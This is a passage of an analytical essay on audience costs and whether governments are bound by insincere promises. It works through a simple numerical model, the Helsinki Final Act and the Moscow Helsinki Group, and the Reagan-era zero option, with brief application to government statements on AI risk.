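The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a government gains *g* by making a statement now and would gain *B* by doing the opposite later. If it reverses itself, there is a probability *q* that someone who matters will invoke the statement, in which case the government incurs an audience cost of *k*. The expected audience cost of reversing is therefore *qk*.

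If *B* is greater than *qk*, the government reverses itself, gaining *B* but losing *qk* on average. If *B* is smaller, it keeps its word and goes without *B*. Had it never spoken, it could have taken *B* without a penalty. So by speaking, it loses either *qk* or *B*, whichever is smaller, and speaking was worthwhile only if *g* is larger than that loss.

Let *g* be 3, *B* be 5 and *k* be 20.

| Chance that someone invokes the words (*q*) | Expected price of reversing (*qk*) | What the government does | Net result of having spoken |
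|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | Reverses | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 0.2 | 4 | Reverses | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| 0.5 | 10 | Keeps its word | 3 − 5 = −2 |

A government that expects *q* to be 0.1 makes the statement, planning to reverse itself and end up 1 better off than if it had stayed silent. If *q* then rises to 0.2, it still reverses itself, but it would have done better to say nothing. If *q* rises to 0.5, it keeps its word and ends up 2 worse off than if it had stayed silent.

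With these numbers, speaking is worthwhile only if *q* is below 0.15, but the government keeps its word only if *q* is above 0.25. A tactical government that looks ahead and estimates *q* correctly will therefore never say anything that binds it. The same is true for any numbers as long as *g* is smaller than *B*.

Governments do seem to behave like this when they make commitments to go to war. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) argues that states avoid tying their hands because they fear that a commitment will drag them into the wrong war. Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He argues that states are more likely to sink costs when they want to look determined. He limits his claim to decisions about war, where the wrong commitment could be catastrophic. Leaders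 probably fear a sentence about AI safety in a summit communiqué much less, so they may take less care over how it could bind them.

*g* and *q* are separate in the model, but in practice they tend to rise together. A government that wants to win partners or look responsible has to make sure people hear its statement, and those people can quote it later. The government has more freedom over the wording. A vague promise is easier to deny, which lowers *k*, but it may also lower *g* if the partners notice the vagueness.

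### Ways in which insincere words could still bind

Governments sometimes misjudge *q* and *k*. Soviet leaders probably did so when they accepted human rights language at Helsinki in 1975. This mistake is easiest to make when the people who will later quote the statement have not yet organised, or do not yet have access to anyone the government needs.

A government's estimate of the consequences of breaking its word can also be right at first and become wrong when circumstances change. Trump made his September 2026 statements on AI while his party controlled Congress. From January 2027 his opponents will chair the committees that can summon his officials and read those statements back to them. An accident could have a similar effect by making many more people care whether the government keeps a promise that few had noticed.

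Sometimes the immediate gain outweighs any later loss. If *g* in the example were 6 instead of 3, the government would come out ahead whatever the value of *q*, because the most it could lose is 5. It might make the promise hoping to get out of it later, and accept having to keep it if it can't. But a government that is certain it will have to keep its word is hardly insincere, because it has made a bargain it expects to honour.

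The leader who makes a statement may also not be the one who faces the consequences of breaking it. A leader near the end of a term can gain *g* and leave *qk* to a successor. The EU's treatment of Turkey looks a little like this, since Angela Merkel inherited accession talks that followed from a decision other leaders made in 1999.

### What the historical record leaves out

If governments consider the consequences when choosing their words, the cases historians can study are a skewed sample. Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) examined this problem, known as a selection effect, in military threats. A challenger who can see that the other side has a lot at stake will mostly leave it alone, and the few who press on are likely to be unusually determined. So among the crises that actually happen, threats may fail often even when the state making them has strong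 interests, although the usual view was that a state's threats work better the more it has at stake.

Promises have the same problem. Governments with foresight avoid the statements that would bind them most tightly, so those statements are largely missing from the record. The record does include many statements that bound governments little and were later dropped, and counting these would understate how much statements can bind. Governments also tend to keep promises that would be damaging to break, so the largest audience costs may never be incurred. Weeks cites Kenneth Schultz's point that leaders avoid the situations in which we could observe audience costs directly.

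Some evidence is hard to interpret because governments can avoid making clear commitments. Reiter finds no clear violation of an alliance treaty since 1945, once he allows for the treaties' flexible language. That might mean that treaties constrain states, or that states write treaties they can hardly violate. Quek mentions a study by the historian Marc Trachtenberg of a dozen great-power crises, which found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. This is strong evidence against the theory of audience costs if the leaders had committed themselves clearly in public, but much weaker evidence if they had deliberately avoided doing so.

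The bias can also run the other way, with famous cases of governments bound by their own statements overstating the odds that the next statement will bind. A large share of these cases were probably misjudgments, since a government that foresaw being bound would have hedged or kept quiet. They also make better stories than promises that lapsed unnoticed. And later governments can learn from them and word their statements more carefully.

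Sawada and colleagues judge that there is more evidence that audience costs exist than that they are usually large enough to hold a leader to a statement. In their model, small audience costs encourage bluffing, because a government that intends to back down loses little by making the same statement as one that intends to stand firm. The most informative historical cases are probably those where *q* changed for reasons outside the speaker's control, such as an election or a leak. The selection problem is smaller in these cases because the speaker could not have allowed for the change when choosing the words.

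### Who pays

Audience costs may fall on a leader personally or on the whole country. Weeks cites Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith among the scholars who hold that a country can regain its credibility by replacing a leader who bluffed. In McGillivray and Smith's account, foreign governments can punish the leader rather than the state, by refusing to trust a leader who cheated and resuming cooperation once that leader has gone. This gives the leader's own public a reason to remove him, and so gives him a stronger reason to keep his word.

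It has the opposite effect for a successor. A new president never made the promise, so *k* may be close to zero for him, and he may even gain by disowning it. If so, breaking the promise will hurt a successor only if it commits the country and not just the person who made it. A treaty or a law can commit the country, and so can a standing body if someone would have to defend the decision to abolish it. The Shenzhen agreement on military decisions has no such backing and would mainly constrain Trump himself, whose term ends in January 2029. Xi faces no term limit, so any personal penalty for him could last longer, provided that someone in China can impose it.

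Weeks argues that dictators can face punishment at home for breaking their word. Researchers had long assumed that they face little, because nobody can vote them out. Weeks says these audience costs arise only under three conditions. Some group at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader. That group must think worse of a leader who threatens and backs down than of one who never made the threat. Foreigners must also be able to see that the leader is at risk.

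Officials can remove a leader without an election, but each has to worry about moving alone, because a failed plot may end in prison or death. The risk depends largely on whether the leader controls the secret police and senior appointments. Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, and the Soviet officials who removed him in 1964 secured its support first. Nearly all the top officials kept their jobs afterwards, so they had little to fear from his fall. Argentina's military junta ousted three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo and put relatives in positions of power.

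Weeks tested the argument on militarised disputes between states. She found that democracies had no significant advantage in signalling over most autocracies. The exceptions were some monarchies, countries whose political system was new or unstable, and personalist regimes, in which one ruler controls the security services and appointments.

This finding widens the range of governments that could face consequences for breaking their word, but it is about threats of force. Officials who would remove a leader for backing down humiliatingly from a threat might admire him for outwitting the Americans over AI. The finding is also harder to apply to China than one might expect of a one-party state. The single-party regimes in Weeks's study could generate audience costs because their leaders did not usually control promotions and the police. A leader who gains control of both makes his country more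 like a personalist regime, even if the party and its constitution stay the same.

### Promises of restraint and decisive advantage

Most statements on AI risk are promises of restraint or cooperation, and rivals have good reason to doubt such promises more than threats. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that the difference is greatest when a state is gaining power. A rising state's threats become more believable because it will be more willing to fight as it grows stronger. Its promises of restraint become less believable because it may be cooperating only while others can still make trouble for it.

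In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine an extreme version of this problem, asking how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. The worst case for such a promise is that AI gives the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could get the outcomes it wants in every domain and keep that position indefinitely.

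The model is a game between two states. The first knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival does not. The first state promises not to exploit a decisive advantage it expects to gain, and breaking that promise would cost it *m*. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war. If there is no war, the first state gains the advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. An aggressive state would gain *V<sub>D</sub>* by exploiting it but lose *m*, so it keeps its promise only if *V<sub>D</sub>* is no larger than *m*.

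This is the same rule as in the simpler model, with *V<sub>D</sub>* in place of *B* and *m* in place of *qk*. But *V<sub>D</sub>* could be enormous. If *B* were 500 instead of 5, a government facing an audience cost of 20 would break its word even if it were certain that someone would invoke its promise. An aggressive government could therefore feign restraint, wait until it had the advantage and then break its promise.

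The advantage might also reduce the audience cost. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Governments normally hold each other to account because they expect to deal with one another again. A state that could dominate all the others might stop caring whether they wanted to deal with it.

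A restrained government could not prove its restraint by taking on costs up front, because an aggressive one has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm until it is ready and would accept any cost that a restrained one would. A possible change of leader adds to the problem, since an aggressive government may replace a restrained one before the advantage arrives. In the model, the rival holds off from war only if the probability of such a change is no greater than the cost of a preventive war divided by the loss from being attacked later. If that loss were twenty times the cost of the war, the rival would fight whenever the probability was above 5 percent.

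Patell and Guest qualify this argument in several ways. They think it is quite unclear whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, since the state that held it would have to be able to survive any retaliation without unacceptable harm. Adversaries may also be unsure whether the United States is on course to get such an advantage, or whether it would use it against them, so a promise only has to leave an adversary confident enough not to start a war, even if some doubt remains. If the adversary expects to catch up eventually, the promise only needs to last until then.

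Patell and Guest also don't think audience costs would fall to zero, because the United States might lose a good deal by wrecking its reputation and ruling by force when it could have outgrown its rivals instead. They suggest ways to discourage it from breaking a promise, such as giving Congress a stronger say over any first strike. A more speculative proposal is to keep large numbers of American AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would be a reducible cost, and it wouldn't depend on disapproval from voters or allies. But Patell and Guest admit that a sufficiently powerful and aggressive United States might take the chips back by force.

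The objection is strongest for promises that a government could gain decisive power by breaking, such as a promise not to build a certain system or not to use it against a rival. Much of what governments have said about AI risk concerns smaller matters, like reporting incidents and holding talks. Breaking a promise on these matters brings only ordinary gains, so an ordinary audience cost might be enough to prevent it. However, *B* in the model is the gain the government expects, and that expectation may be wrong. Officials who believe they are close to a decisive advantage could break an old promise to get it, even if no such advantage is possible.

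## The Helsinki Final Act

The Helsinki Final Act is a closer precedent for promises between governments that distrust each other, because the Soviet Union and its Western rivals had no community of shared values like the one in Schimmelfennig's account of the EU. Thirty-three European states, the United States and Canada signed this political agreement on 1 August 1975. In it, the Soviet bloc governments promised to respect human rights, and few people expected them to do so. By 1990 most of those governments had lost power. That year a Russian court annulled the conviction of the physicist Yuri Orlov, reasoning that he had only criticised officials for failing to keep international agreements on human rights. Historians disagree about how much the promises of 1975 contributed to these changes.

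### What Moscow wanted and what it conceded

Soviet leaders had been trying to arrange a European security conference since the mid-1960s. They wanted other governments to accept Europe's postwar borders and, by implication, Soviet control of Eastern Europe. In March 1975 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told his allies in Budapest that it would be "a great political victory" if heads of government signed a clear statement of principles, according to the *Record of Conversation of Brezhnev with Leaders of Fraternal Parties* (1975).

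Negotiators met in Geneva from September 1973 to July 1975 and sorted their subjects into "baskets". The first covered principles of security, the second economic cooperation, and the third contacts between people across the Iron Curtain and access to information. Western governments wanted human rights among the principles and freer movement in the third basket. Daniel Fried, a former US ambassador to Poland, writes in the Atlantic Council's *Fifty years later, the Helsinki process stands as a turning point* that Moscow resisted these demands but eventually accepted them to get a document that seemed to confirm the division of Europe.

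Brezhnev was also pressing for a summit on 30 June 1975 and had put off a visit to the United States until after the conference. Davy finds in *Geneva 1973–5* that this impatience gave the West a bargaining advantage.

The Americans did not press that advantage very hard. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Secretary of State Kissinger* (1974), officials suggested telling the Soviet ambassador that Washington could not "deliver" its allies on the third basket but would help find a compromise. Henry Kissinger said the basket would make so little difference that the Soviets could write it "in Swahili", according to Pap's (2025) *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*, a review of a volume of research on the conference.

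Soviet leaders had their own reasons to think the concession harmless. At Yalta in 1945, Stalin had agreed to a declaration on liberated Europe whose promises were not kept. The National Security Archive (2006), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, reports that Brezhnev believed he had an understanding with the Americans that the Act meant fixed borders and non-interference. He assured his allies in Budapest that they had beaten back the "excessive and obnoxious" Western demands on the third basket. The KGB, the Soviet security service, thought it had dissent under control.

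Some officials in Moscow took the matter more seriously. A diary published by the National Security Archive shows that they argued over the third basket throughout 1973. It was kept by Anatoly Chernyaev, who worked for the Central Committee and later advised Mikhail Gorbachev. In a memoir excerpted in Transitions Online's *Looking Back on the Helsinki Final Act*, the chief Soviet negotiator, Anatoly Kovalev, described how hard it was to make concessions on human rights. He called the Act's supporters "renovationists" who helped bring the idea of human rights to the Soviet Union. If he was right, part of the Soviet government wanted the promise to mean something. But he was writing in the 1990s, when former Soviet officials had good reason to remember themselves as reformers.

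Brezhnev knew that a government's signed commitments could be used against it. In the Budapest speech, he boasted that documents he had just signed with the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, placed serious obligations on Britain and gave the bloc "additional political weaponry". He does not seem to have worried that his own signature at Helsinki would give his opponents the same weaponry.

Albania's rulers did see the danger, and theirs was the only European state that stayed out of the conference. In a study of the Albanian archives, included in the volume that Pap reviews, Mëhill Kaba found that they refused partly on ideological grounds and partly because they recognised that their stability depended on isolation.

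### A text that pointed both ways

The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe's *Final Act* (1975) begins with ten principles. In Principle III, the signatories agreed to regard all frontiers in Europe as inviolable, which is what the Soviet Union had wanted from the conference. But Principle I still allowed frontiers to change by peaceful means and by agreement, so the Soviet Union gained less than it appeared to.

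In Principle VI, the signatories agreed not to intervene, directly or indirectly, in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. In Principle VII, they agreed to respect human rights and confirmed that individuals had a right to know their rights and act on them. They also agreed to apply all ten principles equally and to interpret each in light of the others. A Soviet diplomat could therefore answer any complaint about prisoners by citing Principle VI, and a Western diplomat could cite Principle VII in reply.

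The Act was not legally binding as a treaty. The signatories noted that the United Nations could not register it as one, and they promised only to "pay due regard to and implement" its provisions. LeBlanc (2002) notes in *The Helsinki Effect*, a review of a book on the subject, that most people at the time assumed non-intervention would prevail if the two principles conflicted. Governments had successfully used that principle for decades to fend off criticism of how they treated their citizens.

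At the end of the Act, each state promised to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and to meet the others in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

Principle VI covered only intervention by other states, so it gave the Soviet government no obvious answer to a Soviet citizen who quoted Principle VII. That may be one reason the KGB worked so hard in its reports to connect domestic critics with the American embassy.

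### Citizens quote the promise

Soviet newspapers printed the Act in full in August 1975. Many dissidents at first saw the conference as a Western surrender, but by the end of the year they were using the text to ask for international pressure on their government.

On 12 May 1976 Orlov announced a "Group for Assistance of Implementation of the Helsinki Agreements in the USSR", usually called the Moscow Helsinki Group. Its members, about a dozen people, collected evidence of violations and sent it to the governments that had signed the Act. Their early reports covered specific matters such as divided families, blocked mail and telephone calls, and the treatment of prisoners. In *Helsinki's Echo*, Jordan (2025) calls this "radical civil obedience", because the members asked only that the state follow its own constitution and keep its agreements. Jordan also shows how American-backed radio stations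 broadcast the group's findings back to Soviet listeners.

The first official response came within three days. KGB officers picked Orlov up in the street and threatened him with arrest, and the state news agency accused him of trying to make the world doubt that Moscow was sincerely carrying out its obligations, according to *Russians still block mail, telephones*, a newspaper report from August 1976. The authorities insisted that they were complying, when they could have said that the human rights clauses were nobody's business or were not binding. They therefore had to defend their conduct by the standard that their critics had quoted.

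The KGB expressed the same worry in its secret reports. In November 1976, its chairman, Yuri Andropov, sent the party leadership *About the Hostile Actions of the So-called Group for Assistance of Implementation*, which gives the group's aim as "placing in doubt the sincerity" of Soviet efforts to implement the Act. Andropov noted that Orlov wanted the Americans to use the group's material at the Belgrade meeting.

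Andropov also listed three earlier groups, from 1969, 1970 and 1973, which had campaigned for similar causes before the Final Act. He wrote that two had practically ceased to exist and that the KGB had contained the third. Orlov's group did much better, and by January 1977 others had copied it in Lithuania, Ukraine and Georgia. This suggests that the Act helped campaigners, though the comparison is rough because détente had also made it easier for Soviet citizens to meet foreign journalists and diplomats.

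In January 1977 Czechoslovak dissidents published Charter 77, a declaration that compared life in their country with its laws and with the promises its government had made at Helsinki. They also cited two United Nations human rights covenants, which had come into force in Czechoslovakia the year before and, unlike the Final Act, were binding treaties. Historians therefore can't credit the Charter to Helsinki alone.

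The US Congress set up a Helsinki Commission in June 1976 to monitor compliance. Its members were six senators, six representatives and officials from three departments. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican congresswoman, had introduced the bill in 1975, after meeting dissidents on a visit to the Soviet Union that summer. Those dissidents probably influenced her, though less formally than the National Security Archive suggests. It credits the commission to an appeal to her from the Moscow group, which did not yet exist when she introduced the bill.

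Some evidence suggests that the promise restrained even the KGB at this stage. Arrests and harassment of human rights activists were unusually low in 1975 and 1976, which the National Security Archive attributes to official concern for détente and for the Communist parties of Western Europe. The French and Italian parties had begun to criticise Soviet abuses. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary* (2016) show that Andropov had to explain himself to the Politburo in December 1975. He reported that the state held 860 political prisoners and had given 63,108 people "prophylactic" warnings between 1971 and 1974, and he concluded that it would have to go on jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought. For more than a year, then, the KGB used less repression than it wanted. The constraint was real but temporary, and it came from particular audiences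 whose goodwill Moscow needed.

### The crackdown

Officials searched the homes of leading members of the Helsinki groups in Moscow and Ukraine in the winter of 1976–77. Andropov and the prosecutor general wrote in the KGB's *About measures to end the hostile activity* that the groups were doing "serious political damage" to the state. Two weeks later, in a document in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (2018), the KGB complained that Orlov was using the group as a cover to "legalize" anti-Soviet activity. The party leadership approved measures against him and three others the same day.

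By then Moscow was gaining less from détente, and the new American president, Jimmy Carter, was making human rights a main theme of relations with the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities still paid some attention to foreign opinion. A memorandum of April 1978, also published by the Bukovsky Archive, concerned delaying the trials of Orlov and others until a politically suitable time. The delay did little to help Orlov, whom a Moscow court sentenced in May to seven years in a labour camp and five of internal exile.

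Arrests rose sharply from 1979 and peaked in 1983. The remaining members of the Moscow group dissolved it on 6 September 1982, announcing that they could no longer work. Most members were by then in prison or exile, and a 75-year-old colleague, Sofia Kalistratova, was facing charges. Three years later the CIA told the White House that Soviet human rights activity had been "effectively repressed".

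Soviet officials kept praising the Final Act throughout these years. Judging by what happened to the people who quoted it, their words did not stop them from doing what they had promised not to do. Anyone who studied the case only up to 1983 would have had to count it as a failure.

### Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna

The review meetings went on regardless. At Belgrade, from October 1977 to March 1978, American diplomats began raising the cases of named prisoners in front of the other delegations. Governments had previously handled such cases in confidence. The Soviet delegation kept human rights out of the closing statement. The statement contained little more than an agreement to meet again in Madrid in 1980, but this gave activists another date to work towards.

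The American ambassador at Belgrade, Arthur Goldberg, then suggested that the United States needed a private monitoring group, and he helped it get $400,000 from the Ford Foundation. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) describes this group, Helsinki Watch. Its director, Jeri Laber, travelled through Eastern Europe describing herself as a housewife on holiday and hid her notes in her coat pockets. The group published photographs of prisoners, briefed diplomats and kept an office in Madrid long after most journalists had gone home. It also reported on abuses in the United States, because its leaders thought they would lose credibility otherwise.

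Western European delegates in Madrid faced no public pressure to raise human rights, according to Max Kampelman, the US ambassador there. Helsinki Watch set up an international federation in 1982 partly to create that pressure. Its vice chair, Aryeh Neier, also feared that people would dismiss an all-American group as controlled by the Reagan administration. It was harder for Moscow to write off criticism as Cold War propaganda when it came from a Swedish or Austrian committee quoting the Final Act.

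The Madrid meeting lasted until September 1983. The Soviet government got the conference on disarmament in Europe that it wanted, but it had to accept further meetings on human rights and on contacts between people. The Act's process of meetings continued even while the KGB was destroying the groups that had first invoked the Act.

The third review meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986, 20 months after Gorbachev took power. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, offered to hold a human rights conference in Moscow, but Western governments would not agree until they saw changes. Over the next two years the Soviet authorities freed hundreds of political prisoners, let many more people emigrate and stopped jamming Western radio stations. When the meeting closed in January 1989, all 35 states agreed to answer one another's questions about individual human rights cases. Individuals and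 private groups still had no right to file complaints, as Andrei Zagorski points out in the volume that Pap reviews.

At the Moscow conference in the autumn of 1991, the participants declared that human rights commitments were a legitimate concern of all of them and not exclusively an internal affair of the state concerned. By then, they had largely abandoned the reading of Principle VI that Brezhnev had relied on.

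### Gorbachev and the old commitments

Gorbachev's government did far more than Brezhnev's to keep the promises of 1975, but it isn't clear that the promises compelled it to. The Centre for European Reform's *Reliquary* (2025) quotes the Centre's Ian Bond, who observes that Gorbachev could present his reforms as merely carrying out principles that the Soviet Union had already accepted. That would have helped him against conservatives in the party, who could hardly call it treason to keep commitments Brezhnev had signed. In this account, Gorbachev already wanted reform and used the earlier commitments to defend it.

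Oliver Bange, another contributor to the volume that Pap reviews, thinks Gorbachev's government traded concessions on human rights for Western agreement on military security. East German secret police officers saw this as a "sell-out". Orlov's release fits Bange's account quite well. The Soviet authorities took him out of exile and sent him to the United States in 1986 while settling a spy scandal and preparing for the Reykjavik summit with President Reagan.

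If Bange is right, the concessions went somewhat against the government's preferences, which puts them near the top of the scale of constraint. But the pressure came from what the West could offer or withhold. The Final Act contributed by determining what Western governments asked for and by making it awkward to reply that they had no right to ask.

### How Thomas and Snyder built their cases

The political scientist Daniel Thomas named the "Helsinki effect". In *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe* (1999), a chapter in the book that set out the spiral model, he argues that the Act encouraged independent groups to form and justified their contacts with sympathisers in the West. Together, these groups and contacts let citizens challenge governments that had long monopolised public life. He says the effect varied between countries and that he does not want to reduce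 the events of 1989 to a single cause.

Thomas (2001) expanded this into a book, *The Helsinki Effect*, based on government and private records and dozens of interviews with officials and activists from both sides. He uses what political scientists call process tracing, breaking an explanation into links and checking whether the records for each link look as they should if the explanation is true. For example, if Soviet leaders thought the human rights clauses were meaningless, the KGB should not have been secretly warning them about the damage done by people who quoted the clauses.

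The KGB reports are the best evidence in the case because Andropov wrote them for his colleagues rather than a foreign audience. But he wanted those colleagues' permission to arrest dissidents, which gave him a motive to exaggerate the harm dissidents did. Chernyaev suspected that Andropov wrote the December 1975 report to justify the policy of jailing dissidents, which was under criticism abroad.

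In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, the historian Snyder studies the organisations that carried the dissidents' complaints to Western governments. She argues that this network made human rights a central subject of East–West diplomacy. She draws on the archives of Human Rights Watch (the successor to Helsinki Watch), the papers of members of Congress, memoirs and interviews.

These sources show clearly who met whom, and when. For example, Laber briefed 14 ambassadors over lunch in Madrid and came away convinced that they would raise human rights more forcefully. The sources are weaker evidence of whether Soviet decisions changed as a result, because the people in them were judging their own work. Havel told Helsinki Watch in 1990 that without it "our revolution would not be", but he was a guest being generous, and he qualified the claim with "perhaps". The pessimism in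 the same archives is more convincing. Neier remembered a general feeling in the early 1980s that nothing the group did would have much effect in the Soviet bloc, so its members were at least not reading a later victory back into those years.

Interviews given after 1989 may reflect "retrospective determinism", the habit of treating what happened as if it had been bound to happen. Blanton warns against this habit in *The End of the Cold War*.

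### Rival explanations

Many scholars would say economic decline did more than any document to end Communist rule. Eastern economies were stagnating by the late 1970s, and their governments needed Western credit and technology to avoid reforms they feared. Solidarity, the Polish trade union that did more than any other movement to break Communist rule, grew out of strikes over food prices in 1980. Workers would have been angry about the price of meat even without the Final Act.

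Douglas Selvage replies in the volume that Pap reviews. Using the files of Warsaw Pact security services, he finds that the services had crushed organised dissent in most of the bloc by 1982 but could not destroy the network of supporters abroad. Those supporters kept lobbying, and the Communist governments still needed Western money and arms control agreements. Economic weakness was part of why the Act's words came to matter, because it gave the people quoting them leverage.

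This argument is persuasive, but it leaves open whether the Final Act was necessary. Western governments could have tied trade to human rights without any declaration, and Congress did so in 1974 when it made normal trade relations depend on freedom to emigrate. Moscow denounced the law as interference in its internal affairs and cancelled a trade agreement in January 1975. Later in the decade, Moscow found it harder to give that answer to people quoting a text Brezhnev had signed. One comparison can't settle the matter, especially since the law, unlike the Final Act, was an open threat.

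Another difficulty is that more than a decade passed between the signing and the large changes, and a new leader, an arms race and a war in Afghanistan came in between. If the Kremlin had chosen another conservative in 1985, the Final Act might now be an example of empty words. Thomas's defenders can answer that ideas often need a political opening, and that Helsinki kept human rights on the agenda until one came. I think this is right about Vienna, where a forum and a set of demands were ready when Gorbachev wanted agreements, but it does much less to explain why he wanted them.

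In *The Last Utopia* (2010), the historian Samuel Moyn argues that human rights became a popular cause in the 1970s because people had lost faith in grander political projects such as revolutionary socialism. If he is right, activists might have found another text without the Final Act, and Charter 77's use of the covenants supports this view. The earlier Soviet groups count somewhat against it, because they used the language of human rights with much less success. The covenants also had no equivalent of the Belgrade meeting, where 35 governments had to listen to discussion of their own records.

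Michael Cotey Morgan's *The Final Act* (2018), which draws on archives in eight countries, concentrates on the negotiations. In his account, leaders in both blocs hoped the conference would restore a legitimacy they felt they were losing, and Western diplomats got most of their principles into the text. If he is right, the drafters contributed a good deal to the later campaigns. This is broadly consistent with Snyder's evidence, but it suggests that Moscow had lost a negotiation without realizing it, more than that activists had exposed its hypocrisy.

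Fried concludes that the Act did not cause the end of Communist rule but may have encouraged and accelerated the trends behind it. That seems about as much as the evidence supports for 1989. The case for smaller effects is stronger: the KGB's early restraint, the spread of the monitoring groups, and the survival of a forum in which governments had to answer for their conduct.

Americans also used these commitments to press their own government for change. Carl Bon Tempo, also in the volume that Pap reviews, describes how American civil rights leaders cited Washington's human rights commitments when they demanded action on racial discrimination. Immigration reformers invoked the Act's provisions on reuniting families.

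### What carried the effect

Five features seem to have given the promises of 1975 more force than their authors intended:

- A specific text. Orlov's group could match a blocked telephone call or a refused exit visa to something that the government had signed and published.
- Scheduled review. Stalin's declaration at Yalta had no meeting attached at which anyone would ask about it. Belgrade achieved little in itself, but activists prepared for it, and so did the KGB.
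- Organised citizens. They supplied facts that foreign diplomats could not have gathered, at terrible cost to themselves.
- Foreign allies. The KGB could close the Moscow group but not an office in New York or Vienna.
- A government that wanted something in return, whether it was recognition of borders, trade or arms control.

The last of these may have mattered most. Repression in the Soviet Union got steadily worse between 1979 and 1983, even though the text was unchanged, the Madrid meeting was in session for much of the time and the Western network was growing. Détente had broken down, and Soviet leaders expected little from the West in return for good behaviour. The text became useful to the people who quoted it when Gorbachev wanted agreements again.

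## Arms control and climate positions that bound, and others that were dropped

An American arms control proposal that some of its own supporters expected Moscow to refuse became one of the agreements that Gorbachev signed. In that case, and when Britain changed its mind about cluster munitions, a government ended up doing roughly what its words implied. But the United States backed away from a disarmament plan in 1955, a campaign promise on carbon dioxide in 2001 and, by 2005, a list of nuclear disarmament steps it had accepted in 2000.

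### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a missile that could hit Western Europe with little warning. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in Europe from late 1983 and to seek talks on such weapons in the meantime. Large protests followed in most of Western Europe. On 18 November 1981, in a speech that NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. to propose big N-arms cut in Europe* described as hastily arranged, Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. This "zero option" would have required the Soviet Union to scrap about 1,100 missiles, and the United States to give up only missiles it had not yet built.

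The best evidence of a tactical motive is in the minutes of a National Security Council meeting on 13 October 1981, which Barton quotes at length in *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, speaking from a brief by his assistant secretary Richard Perle, wanted a bold plan "to capture world opinion". He said that if the Soviets refused it, they would take the blame and the Europeans would have to accept the missiles. He added that if the Soviets agreed, the West would regain the balance it had lost.

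Officials later disagreed about whether they had designed the offer to fail. *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* reports that Thomas Graham, then at the US arms control agency, told Wittner the aim was to make sure the talks did not succeed. Others denied this. Perle remembered having to persuade Weinberger, who "was afraid the Soviets would accept it". All of them agreed that European public opinion strongly influenced the proposal. According to History News Network, Edwin Meese, one of Reagan's closest advisers, called it a counter-offensive "from a propaganda standpoint". The idea was European, according to Time, and on the night of the speech an assistant secretary of state told a leading peace campaigner, with a chuckle, that the administration had got it from her movement's banners.

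Reagan was probably sincere about the proposal. Fischer argues in *Nuclear Abolitionism, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and the 1987 Intermediate Nuclear Forces Treaty* that Reagan loathed nuclear weapons and saw it as a first step towards abolishing them. He called for their elimination about 150 times as president. He also said the same in private, which is more convincing evidence. In 1981 he drafted a letter to Brezhnev about a world without nuclear weapons, but his secretary of state thought it naive and talked him out of sending it.

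Margaret Thatcher's support for the zero option is a clearer example of insincerity. British officials thought NATO needed the new missiles even if the Soviets removed their SS-20s. The day before Reagan's speech, Thatcher told her advisers that she had misgivings. A few hours after it, she stood beside the West German chancellor and welcomed "a most important initiative". Barton explains that she cared more about keeping Britain's own nuclear force out of the negotiations, and wanted American support for that. She wrote in her memoirs that she had gone along with the zero option hoping the Soviets would never accept it. Memoirs are often unreliable on such points, and a note by Weinberger, catalogued under *Cold War*, describes her as "absolutely delighted" with the proposal after a meeting that evidently took place in December 1981. But she had good reason to sound delighted to Weinberger,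 and the Foreign Office papers support the memoirs.

At a NATO meeting in September 1981, David Gillmore of the British Foreign Office warned against letting "the public posture" start to dictate the negotiating position. His colleagues at the Ministry of Defence were less worried because they were confident that Moscow would refuse, which it did for about five years.

During that time, the offer did little to constrain Washington. Allied governments wanted flexibility, since their voters could see that the talks were going nowhere. In 1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart on an informal "walk in the woods", but it collapsed. In March 1983 Reagan shelved the zero option and proposed equal numbers of missiles instead. Retreating from such a public position did him little political harm, because the allies he was worried about had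 been asking for the change. The American missiles began to arrive late that year, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

Reagan kept promoting the idea in his speeches, and in January 1984 he said he supported "a zero option for all nuclear arms". Two years later Gorbachev proposed abolishing nuclear arms worldwide, starting with a package that included removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe. This proposal was partly tactical too. Savranskaya and Blanton show in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that it came from the Soviet General Staff and would have preserved Moscow's superiority in conventional forces. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, admitted that it contained elements of propaganda.

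At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986 the two leaders agreed in principle to remove the missiles from Europe, but Gorbachev made a deal conditional on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. In late February 1987 he dropped the condition. Notes from the Politburo have him presenting this as a response to public opinion around the world. (Perle told WGBH that Gorbachev gave up the link six weeks after Reykjavik, but the notes put it more than four months after.)

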